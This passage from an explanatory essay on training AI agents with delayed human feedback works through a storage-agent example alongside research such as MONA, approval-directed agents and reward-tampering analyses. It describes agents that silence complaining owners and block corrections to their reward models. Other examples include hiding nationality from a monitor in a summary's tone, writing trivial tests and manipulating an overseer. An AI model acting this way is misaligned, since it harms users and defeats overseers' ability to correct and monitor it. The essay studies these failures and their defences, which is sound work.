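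Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, built a system that uses people's reactions to retrain OpenClaw, an agent people run on their own computers. The system treats the user's next message after each reply as a reaction. A second model reads the message and votes several times on whether the reply was good, bad or neither, and the majority vote becomes a score of +1, −1 or 0. If the message also explains what the agent should have done, the second model condenses it into a short hint.

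The system learns from a hint by running the agent's own model again on the same request with the hint added, then comparing each action's probability with and without it. Suppose the model originally gave DELETE 90% and KEEP 10%, and a hint to check with owners first reverses the two. The log of the new probability divided by the original is −2.2 for DELETE and +2.2 for KEEP. The system caps these values at −1 and +1 so that no single hint can change too much, then multiplies them by the original probabilities. This gives −0.9 for DELETE and +0.1 for KEEP, so training mostly makes DELETE less likely. The agent then acts more as it would with the hint, even on requests that don't include it.

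In the tests, a language model played a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher, each with a preference the agent had to learn. The figures are the average number of sessions before the agent's first reply suited the user in three sessions in a row.

| Method | One agent shared by all three users | A separate agent for each user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
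| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0, a memory tool | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee, a memory tool | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Hints carry more information, but many messages don't contain one, which may be why hints alone were so slow. For a single user, retraining was no faster than giving the agent a memory. The preferences were also very simple, such as avoiding bold text or writing at least 100 tokens, and the simulated users complained immediately.

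The owner of the deleted folder doesn't report her missing project files until day 6. OpenClaw-RL would count her message as a reaction to whatever the agent had just said to her, so the deletion's score would not change. The method could still work for late objections if an engineer first found the log entry for the deletion, then ran the model on the situation from day 0 with the owner's complaint as the hint. Nobody seems to have tested this with delays of days.

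Other systems use cruder measures of people's reactions. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) scores the user's next message between −1 and +1 based on words such as "redo" or "thanks". It sensibly reduces the score when the message has little in common with the earlier exchange, since the user may have moved on. However, it also counts it in the agent's favour when a user carries on without a correction, so it would favour the agent in the shared drive example, where everyone carries on for the first five days.

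Training on sincere reactions can still produce the wrong behavior. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained to earn "love" reactions, which are hearts that users attach to messages. Users tended to leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. In the most heavily trained version, the share of messages that said "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions, and it said goodbye turn after turn to one user who typed gibberish. The hearts depended on when people gave them as well as on what the chatbot had done. Similarly, if owners mostly look for old folders at the end of a quarter, the reward model could learn to penalize deletions in March but not in February.

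People can also train an agent badly by trying to be helpful. In some of the games that Ibarz and colleagues tested, the agent did clearly worse with human raters than with the program that knew the score. The raters had rewarded moves that looked promising, and the agent got stuck repeating them. Similarly, if people rate a storage agent well because "at least it asked this time", it might learn to ask and then delete the folder anyway.

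When an agent has deleted a folder, the most useful reaction may be a person restoring it from the bin. A restore identifies the exact folder and time, it takes effort, and few people do it out of politeness. However, people can restore a folder only while it is still in the bin.

### Judging an act once its outcome is known

The shopping chatbot in the first section misled customers because they rated it before they had seen what they bought. Liang and colleagues explain that an early rating depends on the customer's prediction of how the purchase will turn out, which the chatbot can influence through what it tells her. A customer who rates the chatbot after the product arrives no longer has to predict this. The same applies to a storage agent that reports "removed 40 GB of unused data". On day 0, the owner has to rely on the report that nobody needs the data, but by day 5 she knows whether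 anyone does.

Their method uses a language model to simulate what happens after the purchase, including whether the product meets the customer's needs. The rating comes after the simulation, so nobody has to wait for the product. A storage company could do the same by showing reviewers a simulated account of the next few months for each deleted folder. The labels would be ready on day 0, but they would only be as accurate as the simulation. If the simulation leaves out an owner who comes back for her files, the reviewer is no better informed than before.

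Alternatively, the overseer can wait for the real outcome before scoring an act, which *Steps towards safe AI from online learning* proposes for acts whose effects take time to appear. The longer she waits, the more chance a plan has to affect the evaluation, for instance by getting her replaced with a more lenient rater. The essay therefore suggests checking early that a plan does not interfere with the evaluation, and judging its results later.

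Waiting for later reactions doesn't have to lengthen the correction delay, because only approvals need to wait. When an owner complains on day 6, the company can use the −10 that day. It should record a deletion as approved only after, say, 60 days without a complaint, or when the owner confirms that she doesn't need the folder. During those 60 days the new data will contain objections and hardly any approvals, so the agent will probably keep some folders that it could have deleted, but the company can delete those later.

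## Setting the planning horizon against the delay

An agent that plans far enough ahead can take an objection into account before anyone makes it. Suppose the storage agent's models are no longer outdated. Its world model correctly predicts that the owner will object three steps after the deletion, and its reward model correctly scores the objection at −10. Whether the agent keeps the folder then depends on how far ahead it plans and what else it can do about the objection.

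### An objection three steps away

DELETE earns +3 now and −10 three steps later. KEEP earns +1 now and nothing afterwards. If the planning horizon is shorter than three steps, the −10 lies outside it, so the agent compares +3 with +1 and deletes the folder. With a longer horizon and a discount factor γ, deleting is worth

3 − 10γ³

KEEP is better when this is less than 1, which requires γ to be above about 0.585. At γ = 0.5, the agent foresees the objection but counts it as only −1.25, so it deletes anyway.

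A third option for the agent is to delete the folder and set up a rule that closes any helpdesk ticket mentioning the folder, so that the owner's objection never reaches anyone. The extra work reduces the reward by 1 point, leaving 3 − 1 = 2 at any discount factor. The reward model gives no penalty for closing tickets because nobody has ever rated that. This option always scores higher than KEEP, and it scores higher than plain DELETE once γ exceeds about 0.464.

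| γ | DELETE | KEEP | Delete and silence the owner | Agent's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | DELETE |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 1 | 2 | Delete and silence |
| 0.9 | −4.29 | 1 | 2 | Delete and silence |
| 1 | −7 | 1 | 2 | Delete and silence |

With all three options available, the agent never keeps the folder. Raising the discount factor only moves it from deleting openly to deleting and silencing the owner. Keeping the folder and silencing the owner both avoid the −10, but keeping the folder means giving up 2 points and silencing the owner only 1. The agent would keep the folder if silencing the owner meant giving up more than 2 points, or if silencing failed often enough. At γ = 1, with a chance *f* that the owner gets through anyway, silencing is worth 2 − 10*f*, which is worse than KEEP once *f* exceeds 10%.

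A short horizon removes the agent's motive to block the objection, along with its motive to heed it. The agent deletes the folder but leaves the owner free to object, which at least makes later correction possible. Some designs remove the motive to block objections without shortening the horizon.

The thresholds also change with the delay. With one step per day and γ = 0.9, the foreseen objection makes KEEP better than DELETE only if it comes within 15 days, but it makes silencing better than DELETE if it comes within 21 days. If each step is a single act and the agent carries out 200 acts a day, an objection five days away is 1,000 steps away, and γ has to exceed 0.998 before the agent heeds it. An operator who doesn't know how long a step lasts can therefore learn little from the discount factor.

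### Letting the overseer look ahead

An overseer can look ahead in the agent's place, an idea Christiano set out in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*. The agent estimates how the overseer would rate each available act if she considered it at length, and takes the act with the highest expected rating. It doesn't add up later rewards, but its choices still reflect expected consequences because the overseer gives higher ratings to acts she expects to turn out better.

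Suppose the overseer thinks there is a chance *p* that the owner still needs the folder on the shared drive. She rates DELETE at 3 − 10*p* and KEEP at 1, so KEEP rates higher when *p* is above 20%. In that case, an agent that considers only today will keep the folder.

The overseer's ratings depend on whether she forecasts the owner's loss or the owner's complaints. If she forecasts the loss, she subtracts 10*p* whether or not the owner can complain, so she always rates deleting and silencing 1 point below plain DELETE, and the agent never chooses it. If she forecasts complaints, she sees that the ticket rule will prevent them and rates deleting and silencing at 2, above KEEP, so she would reward the agent for making complaints impossible.

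Ratings also have to reflect how bad a mistake would be. In Christiano's example, an agent must decide whether to drive across a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing. If the agent expects the overseer to know whether the bridge will hold, and to give 1 to whichever act turns out best and 0 to the others, it will drive across, because that has a 99% chance of earning the 1. The overseer should instead rate driving onto a bridge that collapses very low and penalize too much caution slightly, or give high ratings only when the agent knew the bridge was safe.

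The drawback is that the agent's decisions can be no better than those of the agent or the overseer, whichever is weaker. An approval-directed chess program plays the moves that look good to the overseer, which may not be the moves that win. The overseer rarely has to give the rating in person, so Christiano hopes to raise this limit by having the agent predict what she would say after hours of thought and with many assistants. He also expects careless ratings to produce an aimless agent rather than one that works against its users. He seems right that carelessness wouldn't lead the agent to silence its owner, but an overseer who carelessly rates every deletion +3 will still lose project folders.

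Nor does any of this help an overseer who, on day 0, has no idea that the owner will come back.

### What happens when an agent adds up people's praise

Developers need to know what kind of signal people give before they choose a planning horizon. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) found that researchers who trained agents on live human feedback had nearly always chosen low discount factors (γ). They usually set γ between 0.7 and 0.9, and in TAMER it was 0, whereas γ is rarely below 0.9 with programmed rewards. One team used 0.99, but its steps lasted five milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only about 13% of its full value.

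People tend to praise more than they criticise. In two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive than negative reward in total, even though eight of them were training Tetris agents that couldn't clear ten lines a game. Suppose an agent can walk in a circle and collect slightly more praise than criticism on each lap. If reaching the goal ends the session, the agent gets no more praise after finishing. With γ = 1, circling forever is then worth more than any finite reward for reaching the goal. At γ = 0.99, a circle that earns an average of 0.5 per step is worth about 50. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem.

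The first test used 19 reward models that people had trained for the game in which a car rocks its way up a hill. With a discount factor (γ) of 1, all 19 led to the worst possible performance, and with γ = 0.99, 18 did. In the second test, online workers trained a simulated robot to find water in a grid of 30 squares, with discount factors from 0 to 1. Success fell steadily as γ rose. Of the 42 resulting reward models, 35 contained at least one loop that an agent with γ = 1 would have followed forever.

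A far-sighted storage agent could have the same problem if colleagues thank it for each tidy-up. Finishing the job would end the thanks, so it might move the same files between two archives indefinitely.

Knox and Stone fixed the robot's problem by sending it back to the start whenever it reached the water, so that finishing no longer stopped it from receiving more praise. All the discount factors below 1 then worked about equally well, and 0.99 had the highest rate of full success.

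The far-sighted robots had also learned more. Of the 19 that people had trained successfully at γ = 0.99, 18 could reach the water from each of ten squares off the usual path. When the researchers blocked that path, 9 of the 19 found another way round, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values. Robots with short horizons mostly learn the route that people praised, but a long horizon can let a robot learn where people want it to go. Similarly, a far-sighted storage agent might learn that people want to find their work again, where a short-sighted one would learn only which folders to leave alone.

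This success depended on a planner that updated its estimates for the whole grid about 40 times per step. When the planner concentrated its updates on squares near the robot, as many algorithms for larger problems do, performance dropped sharply. Knox and Stone therefore recommended short horizons for practical use and long ones for research.

### MONA

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) turns approval with a short horizon into a training method. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, where "myopic" means short-sighted. The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps. Setting up the ticket rule on Monday and deleting the folder on Tuesday would be an example.

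Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to maximise the discounted sum of all its rewards. MONA trains it to maximise only

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the situation at step *i*, aᵢ is the act, rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the act improves future prospects. She has to make that estimate without seeing what the act led to.

Ordinary training credits Monday's ticket rule for keeping an objection from arriving later in the week, so the agent learns to set up such rules. Under MONA, the rule earns only Monday's reward, which is a small penalty plus whatever approval the overseer gives it. She can discourage the rule without recognising it as sabotage, as long as she sees no good reason for it and rates it below an ordinary day's tidying. Lindner, one of the researchers, told Filan in a 2025 podcast interview that the preparations for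 this kind of hack tend to look very strange to people.

Farquhar and colleagues also prove a version of this claim. When a MONA agent chooses an act, it has an incentive to influence the current situation, reward and approval, but not later ones, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence them all. One problem remains, because a MONA agent still gains by making its current act look better than it is.

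### Three tests

In the first test, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, wrote Python programs without anyone supplying a reliable way to check them. It first wrote ten test cases for each problem, and another language model scored these for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Then it wrote the program and earned a reward for the share of its own tests that the program passed. There were 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. (The model was already so well trained on such problems that the researchers had to tell it to be a bad programmer, so that it had something to learn.)

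With ordinary training, the agents learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. In Lindner's example, a counting problem, the test expects zero for an empty list, and the program always returns zero. These agents had a higher measured reward than the MONA agents but wrote worse programs, which did badly on tests the researchers had kept back.

Filan doubted how much of this was due to MONA. If trivial tests score as well as thorough ones, a short-sighted agent has no reason to prefer either, and the result depends on which kind it happens to write first. Lindner conceded that the scoring model probably favoured thorough tests slightly, although its instructions mentioned only correctness, and that the team hadn't tested a scorer that judged correctness alone. But he pointed out that ordinary training with the same scorer still produced the hack. He also thinks human overseers can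 fairly be modelled as having a vague sense that trivial tests are odd. So MONA appears to need an overseer who prefers honest work at least slightly.

The second test used invented loan applications. The applicant's nationality predicted the correct decision every time, but whether their income exceeded their expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. The agent first summarised the application, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The agent then decided from its summary, earning +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one. Without nationality, it could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

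The MONA agent scored about 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher, which it could do only by using nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The ordinary agent had learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary. It wrote a favourable summary for a Welsh teacher who had $355 left after a year's expenses, but for an English teacher with otherwise identical details it emphasised how little money she had left. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply and the MONA agent's didn't change.

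The third test was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for every other step. People wanted only one box in the hole, and the camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. But the agent could block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. With accurate approval and a horizon of one step, the agent did what people wanted, but it blocked the camera more often as the horizon grew.

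When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval, the short-sighted agent solved the task less reliably. Even with large errors, though, they could find a somewhat longer horizon that gave good performance without the hack. In another run, they started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA trained it to stop. This is encouraging for an operator whose agent has already learned something bad, although an office network is much more complex than the small grid they tested.

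### Why a late objection is an awkward signal for MONA

MONA's protection depends on the overseer not scoring an action by its results. In a variation on the loan test, a frozen copy of the model made each decision from the agent's summary, and the outcome was used as approval for the summary. The agent quickly learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy, and the hack returned even though the agent was still optimising only one step.

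A late objection is a result of this kind. If the company scores each deletion by whether anyone has complained after 60 days, an act that prevents complaints will score better, and the one-step horizon no longer protects the owner. Farquhar and colleagues compare their approach with that of Liang's team, who had people rate a chatbot after seeing a simulated outcome. Collecting ratings after the outcome helps against an agent that misleads people within a single step, but it can bring back hacks that take several steps.

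The researchers rank six ways of producing approval, from safest to least safe. The examples from the shared drive are invented.

| What the approval is based on | On the shared drive |
| --- | --- |
| The overseer predicts how she would finish the task herself after this act | An engineer asks whether the deletion fits her own plan for the drive |
| The overseer predicts how useful the act will be if the agent carries on | She asks whether the deletion looks wise, given what the agent usually does |
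| A stronger predictor makes the forecast for her | A research team or a betting market forecasts the effects |
| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulation or for real, and scores the result | She completes the clean-up on a copy of the drive |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulation | The agent completes the clean-up on the copy |
| The agent finishes the task for real | The company waits and counts the complaints |

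The last row is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning. The experiments above used the approach in the second row, which Farquhar and colleagues expect to be the right choice in many cases. A stronger predictor isn't necessarily safer. In the loan test, traders in a betting market might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward, and so lead the overseer to approve the hack without understanding it. An overseer who forecasts complaints instead of losses would make the same mistake.

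The company can still use late objections to inform the overseer. If she learns from last quarter's complaints that owners often want deleted project folders back, she can give the next such deletion a low rating on the day it happens, before anyone knows how it will turn out. The agent then can't raise the rating of a particular deletion by silencing the folder's owner. But an agent that suppressed enough complaints could still distort what she learns from them.

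### What a short horizon costs

A MONA agent will almost by definition earn less measured reward than an ordinary one. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game of Go between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts thought the move was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who rated moves by her own foresight would have discouraged it.

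The size of the loss depends on the overseer's forecasts. If her approval equals the true future value of each act under the best possible policy, the MONA agent performs as well as any agent could. If it equals the future value under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as that expert. A storage engineer's judgement is probably good enough for tidying a drive, since few people want the agent to find a strategy for this that no expert would think of.

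Farquhar and colleagues recommended more monitoring, rather than MONA, as the first step for the systems of early 2025. They made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare disguised failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them. They write that training an agent against a weak monitor is like treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because it selects for behaviour that the monitor can't detect.

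Developers can also choose a horizon between one step and the whole task. The agent then counts rewards over the next *M* steps, plus the overseer's approval of the state it has reached, and ignores later rewards. If objections take at least three steps to arrive, a storage agent with a two-step horizon can plan the order of its file moves without gaining from a ticket rule. The shortest delay limits the horizon, so two steps would be too long if even a few owners noticed on the first day.

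Even then, an agent may find a long hack by accident if its early steps earn reward on their own. When the researchers made the camera harder to block, longer horizons became safe. But an operator usually won't know how many steps the easiest hack takes, and has to guess cautiously.

### Whether one step can contain a whole plan

Christiano considers an approval-seeking agent with a horizon of one step far less dangerous than one that looks further ahead. His example is AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that maximises its own future reward. A far-sighted AIXI would seize control of its reward if it could, however long that took, whereas an AIXI with a one-step horizon would try only if it could succeed within that step.

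The objection is that a single step can contain the whole plan. One act might launch a program that cuts the overseer off from her terminal, takes as long as it needs to break into the terminal, and then enters the maximum approval for the act that launched it. A one-step horizon gives no protection against this if the agent expects that entry to count as its rating.

Suppose the company treats a week of tidying the shared drive as one act and scores it on Friday. The deletion, the owner's objection and the ticket rule all fall within that act. An agent with a horizon of one step then chooses between totals of −7, 1 and 2, and silences the owner. Developers who train a language model with a single score for a whole task are in the same position, whatever discount factor they set, because the outcome depends on how much can happen before the score arrives.

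Christiano's main answer is to make the steps too small to contain a plan for taking control. If the agent has to propose whole plans, he would have the overseer watch them unfold. Farquhar and colleagues similarly advise that a step be no larger than the overseer can judge accurately, and well below the size at which it could do unacceptable damage. Their agents sometimes hacked within one step, by writing programs that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer. A penalty for long programs mostly prevented this. They argue that such hacks are easier to spot than ones spread over many steps, which is plausible for a short program but less so for a script that touches ten thousand files.

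Christiano's other answer is to have the overseer rate actions the agent didn't take. Suppose the agent can do nothing or manipulate her. If she hasn't been manipulated, she would rate doing nothing at 0.8 and manipulation at 0. Once manipulated, she would rate doing nothing at 0 and manipulation at 1. A one-step reward maximiser would get 0.8 by doing nothing and 1 by manipulating her, so it manipulates her.

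An approval-directed agent instead asks how she will rate both acts, given a chance *P* that someone has manipulated her by then. It expects 0.8(1 − *P*) for doing nothing and *P* for manipulation, so it manipulates her only if *P* is above about 44%. But *P* depends partly on what the agent itself will do, so if it starts out believing that it will manipulate her, that belief can be self-fulfilling. Christiano accepts this and thinks the main danger is outsiders who might displace the overseer and reward the agent for helping them. He relies more on small steps than on this argument.

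### The dispute over short-sighted training

Ngo argued in 2020 that short-sighted training gives up too much. Suppose an agent sends an email and nobody can yet tell whether it was a good one. With ordinary training, the overseer can give the email a reward of 0 and reward the agent later, when a helpful reply arrives, and the algorithm assigns the credit to the email. With short-sighted training, she has to predict the email's likely effects before she rates it. The loss would be greatest for agents that are supposed to find new strategies, because she can't tell how good an unfamiliar act is.

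He also argues that the two kinds of feedback are closer than they look. If M(s, a) is a perfect approval score for act *a* in situation *s*, then

r(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ · maxₐ′ M(s′, a′)

is a reward function that leads a far-sighted agent to the same acts, where s′ is the next situation. When the agent adds up these rewards along its best path, each subtracted term cancels against the next step's approval, and M(s, a) is what remains. So approval has no special safety in principle. Defenders of short-sighted training accept the algebra but ask why anyone would do this, since the approval score has already settled how much credit each act deserves.

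Defenders reply that, in practice, somebody has to predict an act's long-term effects, because nobody can wait a hundred years to give feedback on it. If the agent makes the prediction, people have to trust it to choose what they would consider good, and they don't yet know how to ensure that. They conclude that the overseer should make the prediction, with help if needed. They also think that small errors in approval do less damage. In one well-known case, an agent playing a boat-racing game drove in circles to collect points and never finished the race. A person rating each turn of the wheel would not have approved of the circles. Ngo answers that a person watching that closely could have stopped the circles under ordinary training too.

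One objection to relying on the overseer's forecasts is that, like rewards, they can go wrong over many steps. Filan retells an example in which an agent is writing a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph, imagines the finished book and likes it, without realising that it will be propaganda for AI. Her approval then rewards the opening of a long manipulative plan, even though the agent optimises only one paragraph at a time. Lindner's general answer is that such a plan would have to look at least as good to her as an honest one, and that training gives the agent no special reason to search for plans that mislead her over many steps.

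One suggested compromise lets the overseer see the whole sequence of acts before rating each one. Ngo replies that this restores the original danger. If the agent's acts have misled her about how well things turned out, she will approve of every act that led to that outcome, as the ordinary algorithm would have done. The loan test with the frozen copy supports his objection.

The two sides agree that an agent can still plan ahead after short-sighted training. A language model may have learned to plan from its other training, and Farquhar and colleagues warn that it could pursue a hack that MONA never rewarded. Setting γ to 0 changes what training reinforces, but the operator still has to watch what the agent does.

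The main remaining dispute is whether the overseer can remain more capable than the agent. Defenders expect her to do so with the help of other AI systems, which would often let her judge an act without waiting for its results. If she can't, Ngo's argument that she needs to see the results becomes much stronger.

The storage agent is far less capable than its overseer, and its owners take only days to object. The company could therefore wait for the results, provided that the agent cannot reach the helpdesk. For a contract that nobody will look for until a dispute three years from now, the company has to rely on someone's forecast.

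## Keeping the agent from blocking or steering the correction

The storage agent still has to decide whether to keep or delete ten old project folders. Its world model correctly predicts that developers will install a corrected reward model after the third folder. Until then, the agent deletes folders because DELETE scores +3 and KEEP scores +1. Under the corrected model, DELETE scores −10, so the agent will keep the other seven folders. The agent could prevent the installation by changing a setting, but it would lose 1 point for doing so.

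Whether the agent blocks or steers the correction depends on which reward model it uses to score what happens afterward. Under the current model, it loses 2 points for each folder it keeps instead of deleting, so the correction lowers its score by 14 points.

### Scoring the time after the correction

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how three kinds of agent would treat a change to their own reward function. A standard agent maximises

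Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

where Sₜ is the situation at time *t* and Θₜ is the reward model in use at that time. It goes for the largest total of the rewards it will actually receive, whichever model they come from.

The other two agents score the whole future with the reward model they have now. At time *k* they maximise

Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₖ), for all *t* after *k*

They differ in how they predict Sₜ. A change-aware agent predicts that it will act on the new reward model once it has one. A change-blind agent plans as if it would go on acting on the current model for ever. (Everitt and colleagues call them TI-considering and TI-ignoring, where TI stands for time inconsistency, the reversals in behaviour that come with a changing reward function.)

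| Agent | Total if it allows the correction | Total if it blocks it | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 3 × 3 + 7 × 1 = 16 | 10 × 3 − 1 = 29 | Block |
| Change-aware | 3 × 3 + 7 × 1 = 16 | 10 × 3 − 1 = 29 | Block |
| Change-blind | 10 × 3 = 30 | 10 × 3 − 1 = 29 | Allow |

The standard agent blocks this correction only because the new model gives fewer points. If the new model gave +5 for keeping a folder, the standard agent would expect 9 + 35 = 44 points and allow the change, while the change-aware agent would still compare 16 with 29. The standard agent would score even higher by installing a reward model of its own that gives +100 for everything.

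The change-aware agent would give up as many as 14 points to block the correction. Faster correction strengthens this incentive, since the agent would lose 18 points if the new model arrived after the first folder. A lower discount factor weakens it. With one step per folder and γ = 0.9, the agent values the loss at 7.6 points and still blocks, but at γ = 0.5 it values the loss at only half a point, which is less than it would give up by blocking, so it doesn't block.

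The change-blind agent expects to delete all ten folders, so it has no incentive to block the correction. Because its forecast is wrong, it might waste its first few steps queuing all ten folders for deletion, then have to remove seven from the queue later. Like the other agents, it also deletes the first three folders.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the three agents with a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. People want only diamonds there, but the agent starts with a faulty reward function that favours rocks. Stepping on the user's square corrects the reward function. On two other squares, the agent can switch the value of a rock or a diamond between −1 and +1. A standard agent does best by setting both values to +1 and collecting everything. A change-aware agent stays away from the user and the switches, and collects rocks. A change-blind agent neither avoids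 the user nor uses the switches, and ends up collecting diamonds.

The change-blind agent gets its correction because the user's square is on its direct route. It has no reason to look for corrections, so if it had to fetch its own updates, it might never do so. On the shared drive, developers would therefore have to deliver the new reward model themselves.

### What these results assume

The result for the change-blind agent rests on two assumptions. The first is that the reward model is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's own acts. If the company published the agent's reward model, and departments gave more folders to an agent whose model looked cautious, the agent could gain by altering its model. The second is that the reward model scores situations without regard to which reward model will be in use later.

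The result for the change-aware agent also assumes that the reward model contains no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise the agent might alter its reward model just to learn something from people's reactions. When all three assumptions hold, the agent's only possible reason to interfere with its reward model is to preserve it.

Everitt and colleagues claim only that a standard agent *may* have a reason to tamper, because their proofs use causal diagrams, which can rule out a motive but can't prove that one exists. For example, the agent has no reason to tamper if its reward model already gives everything the highest possible score.

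One advantage of a change-aware agent is that it protects its reward model from accidents. But a company that expects to correct its agent every few weeks will probably prefer a change-blind one. Developers may also make this choice without noticing when they pick a learning algorithm. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning, which updates its estimates using the next action that looks best, tends to produce change-blind agents. Some versions of SARSA, which uses the next action the agent actually takes, may produce change-aware ones.

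Even a change-blind agent, which ignores possible changes to its reward model, can have a reason to silence the owner. If its current model assigns −10 to an angry message, the agent expects more reward from preventing the message, whether or not anyone retrains it later.

### Acts that produce their own approval

An agent can also influence the reactions used to retrain it without interfering with the retraining itself. In one thought experiment, developers set up an agent so that asking a person before an act scores 2 points more than acting without asking, whatever else the agent learns. The agent is considering giving someone heroin. If it asks first, he says no, but if it gives him the drug without asking, it sees his ecstasy and concludes that he likes heroin.

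| What the agent does | Learned score for giving heroin unasked | Learned score for asking first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gives him heroin | 5 | 7 |
| Asks first | −1 | 1 |

Asking scores higher than giving heroin in both rows. But an agent that maximises the score it will end up with compares the 5 for giving heroin in the top row with the 1 for asking in the bottom row, so it gives him the drug.

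The storage agent could do something similar by adding the space it frees to each owner's personal quota. Owners who would have refused permission might thank it that day, and the company would train the next reward model on their thanks.

One suggested fix is for the agent to choose each action using its current estimate of the reward function, and learn from the result only afterwards. The agent would then ask about the heroin, because asking scores 2 points higher on any estimate. Critics reply that the current estimate also depends on the agent's earlier actions. For example, after a month of thank-you messages, the storage agent's estimate already favours deletion.

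### Learning that the agent can't influence

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, defined what it would take to rule this out. They call a learning process uninfluenceable if the correct reward function depends only on facts about the environment, and the agent's experience only helps it discover those facts. In symbols,

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

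where R is a reward function, *h* is the history of the agent's acts and observations, and μ is one of the environments the agent might be in. Experience changes the agent's beliefs about μ, but the link from μ to R stays fixed.

One example is an instruction to maximise the reward function written in an envelope. The agent can't influence a function that someone wrote an hour ago, but if someone will write the function an hour from now, the agent can write it itself. A third version of the instruction refers to what people *would* have written in an hour's time if they had never turned the agent on. The agent can still put its own note in the envelope, but that note gives it no information about what people would have written.

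Armstrong and colleagues also define a weaker property. A process is unriggable if the agent's choice of policy cannot change the reward function it learns on average. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an agent can still manipulate some unriggable ones. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can change this rule so that it earns the reward if the other side wins. Either way, there is a one-half chance that the reward will be for a White win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the change, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

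Even so, an agent with an unriggable process never chooses a policy that is certain to be worse by every reward function it might learn. The heroin agent does choose such a policy. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process can lead to such a choice if its reward functions are suitably relabelled.

In a small grid used to test this, an agent could collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, and each step cost 0.1. Asking either of its two parents settled which career was right. If the agent asked neither, it gave each career's rewards half weight. In one version, the agent already knew that both parents would say "doctor", so it avoided them and took the money, which it counted as worth 4.9. The result was worth −0.1 under the reward function its parents would have given it.

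A second agent aimed to maximise whatever reward function its mother would have named if asked. It went directly to the stethoscope and earned a reward of 0.9. A storage agent that treats silence as partial approval has the same reason to avoid asking an owner it expects to say no.

Developers can make any learning process uninfluenceable in the same way, by using the reward function that the agent would have learned under a fixed default policy. Late objections make the default hard to choose. If the default is to delete nothing, no owner would have lost a folder or complained, so the agent ignores the complaint that does arrive. Everitt and colleagues mention this drawback in general terms. A better default for the storage agent would be to ask every owner and delete nothing, but that helps only if owners know on day 0 what they will want later.

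Uninfluenceable learning has an advantage over change-blindness because the agent can plan for a correction without resisting it. Suppose the agent thinks the right score for deleting a project folder is either −10 or +3, with a 50% chance of each. Deletion is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 10 = −3.5 on average, so the agent keeps all ten folders, including the three that a change-blind agent would delete.

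The drawback is that developers have to get a great deal right in advance. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. Someone therefore has to define "owner", "asking" and "objection" before the agent starts, which is a problem for a company that relies on fixing mistakes as they turn up. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent that infers people's preferences depends heavily on its assumptions about how their reactions relate to those preferences. If the assumptions are wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid complaint as uninformative, or it may interrogate people to find out what they want.

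Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. The agent would learn in an uninfluenceable way but be change-blind about the learning process, so that developers could replace the process if it caused problems. This design looks more practical because it doesn't require the first set of definitions to be perfect.

### Rating acts that the agent didn't take

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, start from the assumption that an agent can tamper with any feedback it receives. Their method separates the act that the agent carries out from the act that people rate:

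1. The agent draws two acts independently from its policy.
2. It carries out one of them and asks the overseer about the other.
3. She rates the act she was asked about. The act that the agent carried out may distort this rating before it reaches the training software.
4. Training makes the act in the question more or less likely, depending on the rating. The act that the agent carried out gets no credit.

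Suppose the storage agent can either keep a folder or tamper with the rating form so that the form adds 5 to every rating. The overseer would rate keeping the folder +1 and tampering 0. If she rates each action after the agent takes it, tampering gets 0 + 5 = 5 and the agent learns to tamper.

Suppose an agent trained with decoupled approval tampers 10% of the time. A question about any act then gets the same average bonus of 0.5. Keeping the folder averages 1.5 and tampering averages 0.5, so keeping stays 1 point ahead and the agent learns to stop tampering. The overseer doesn't have to recognise the tampering, and the agent doesn't have to wait for her answer before it acts.

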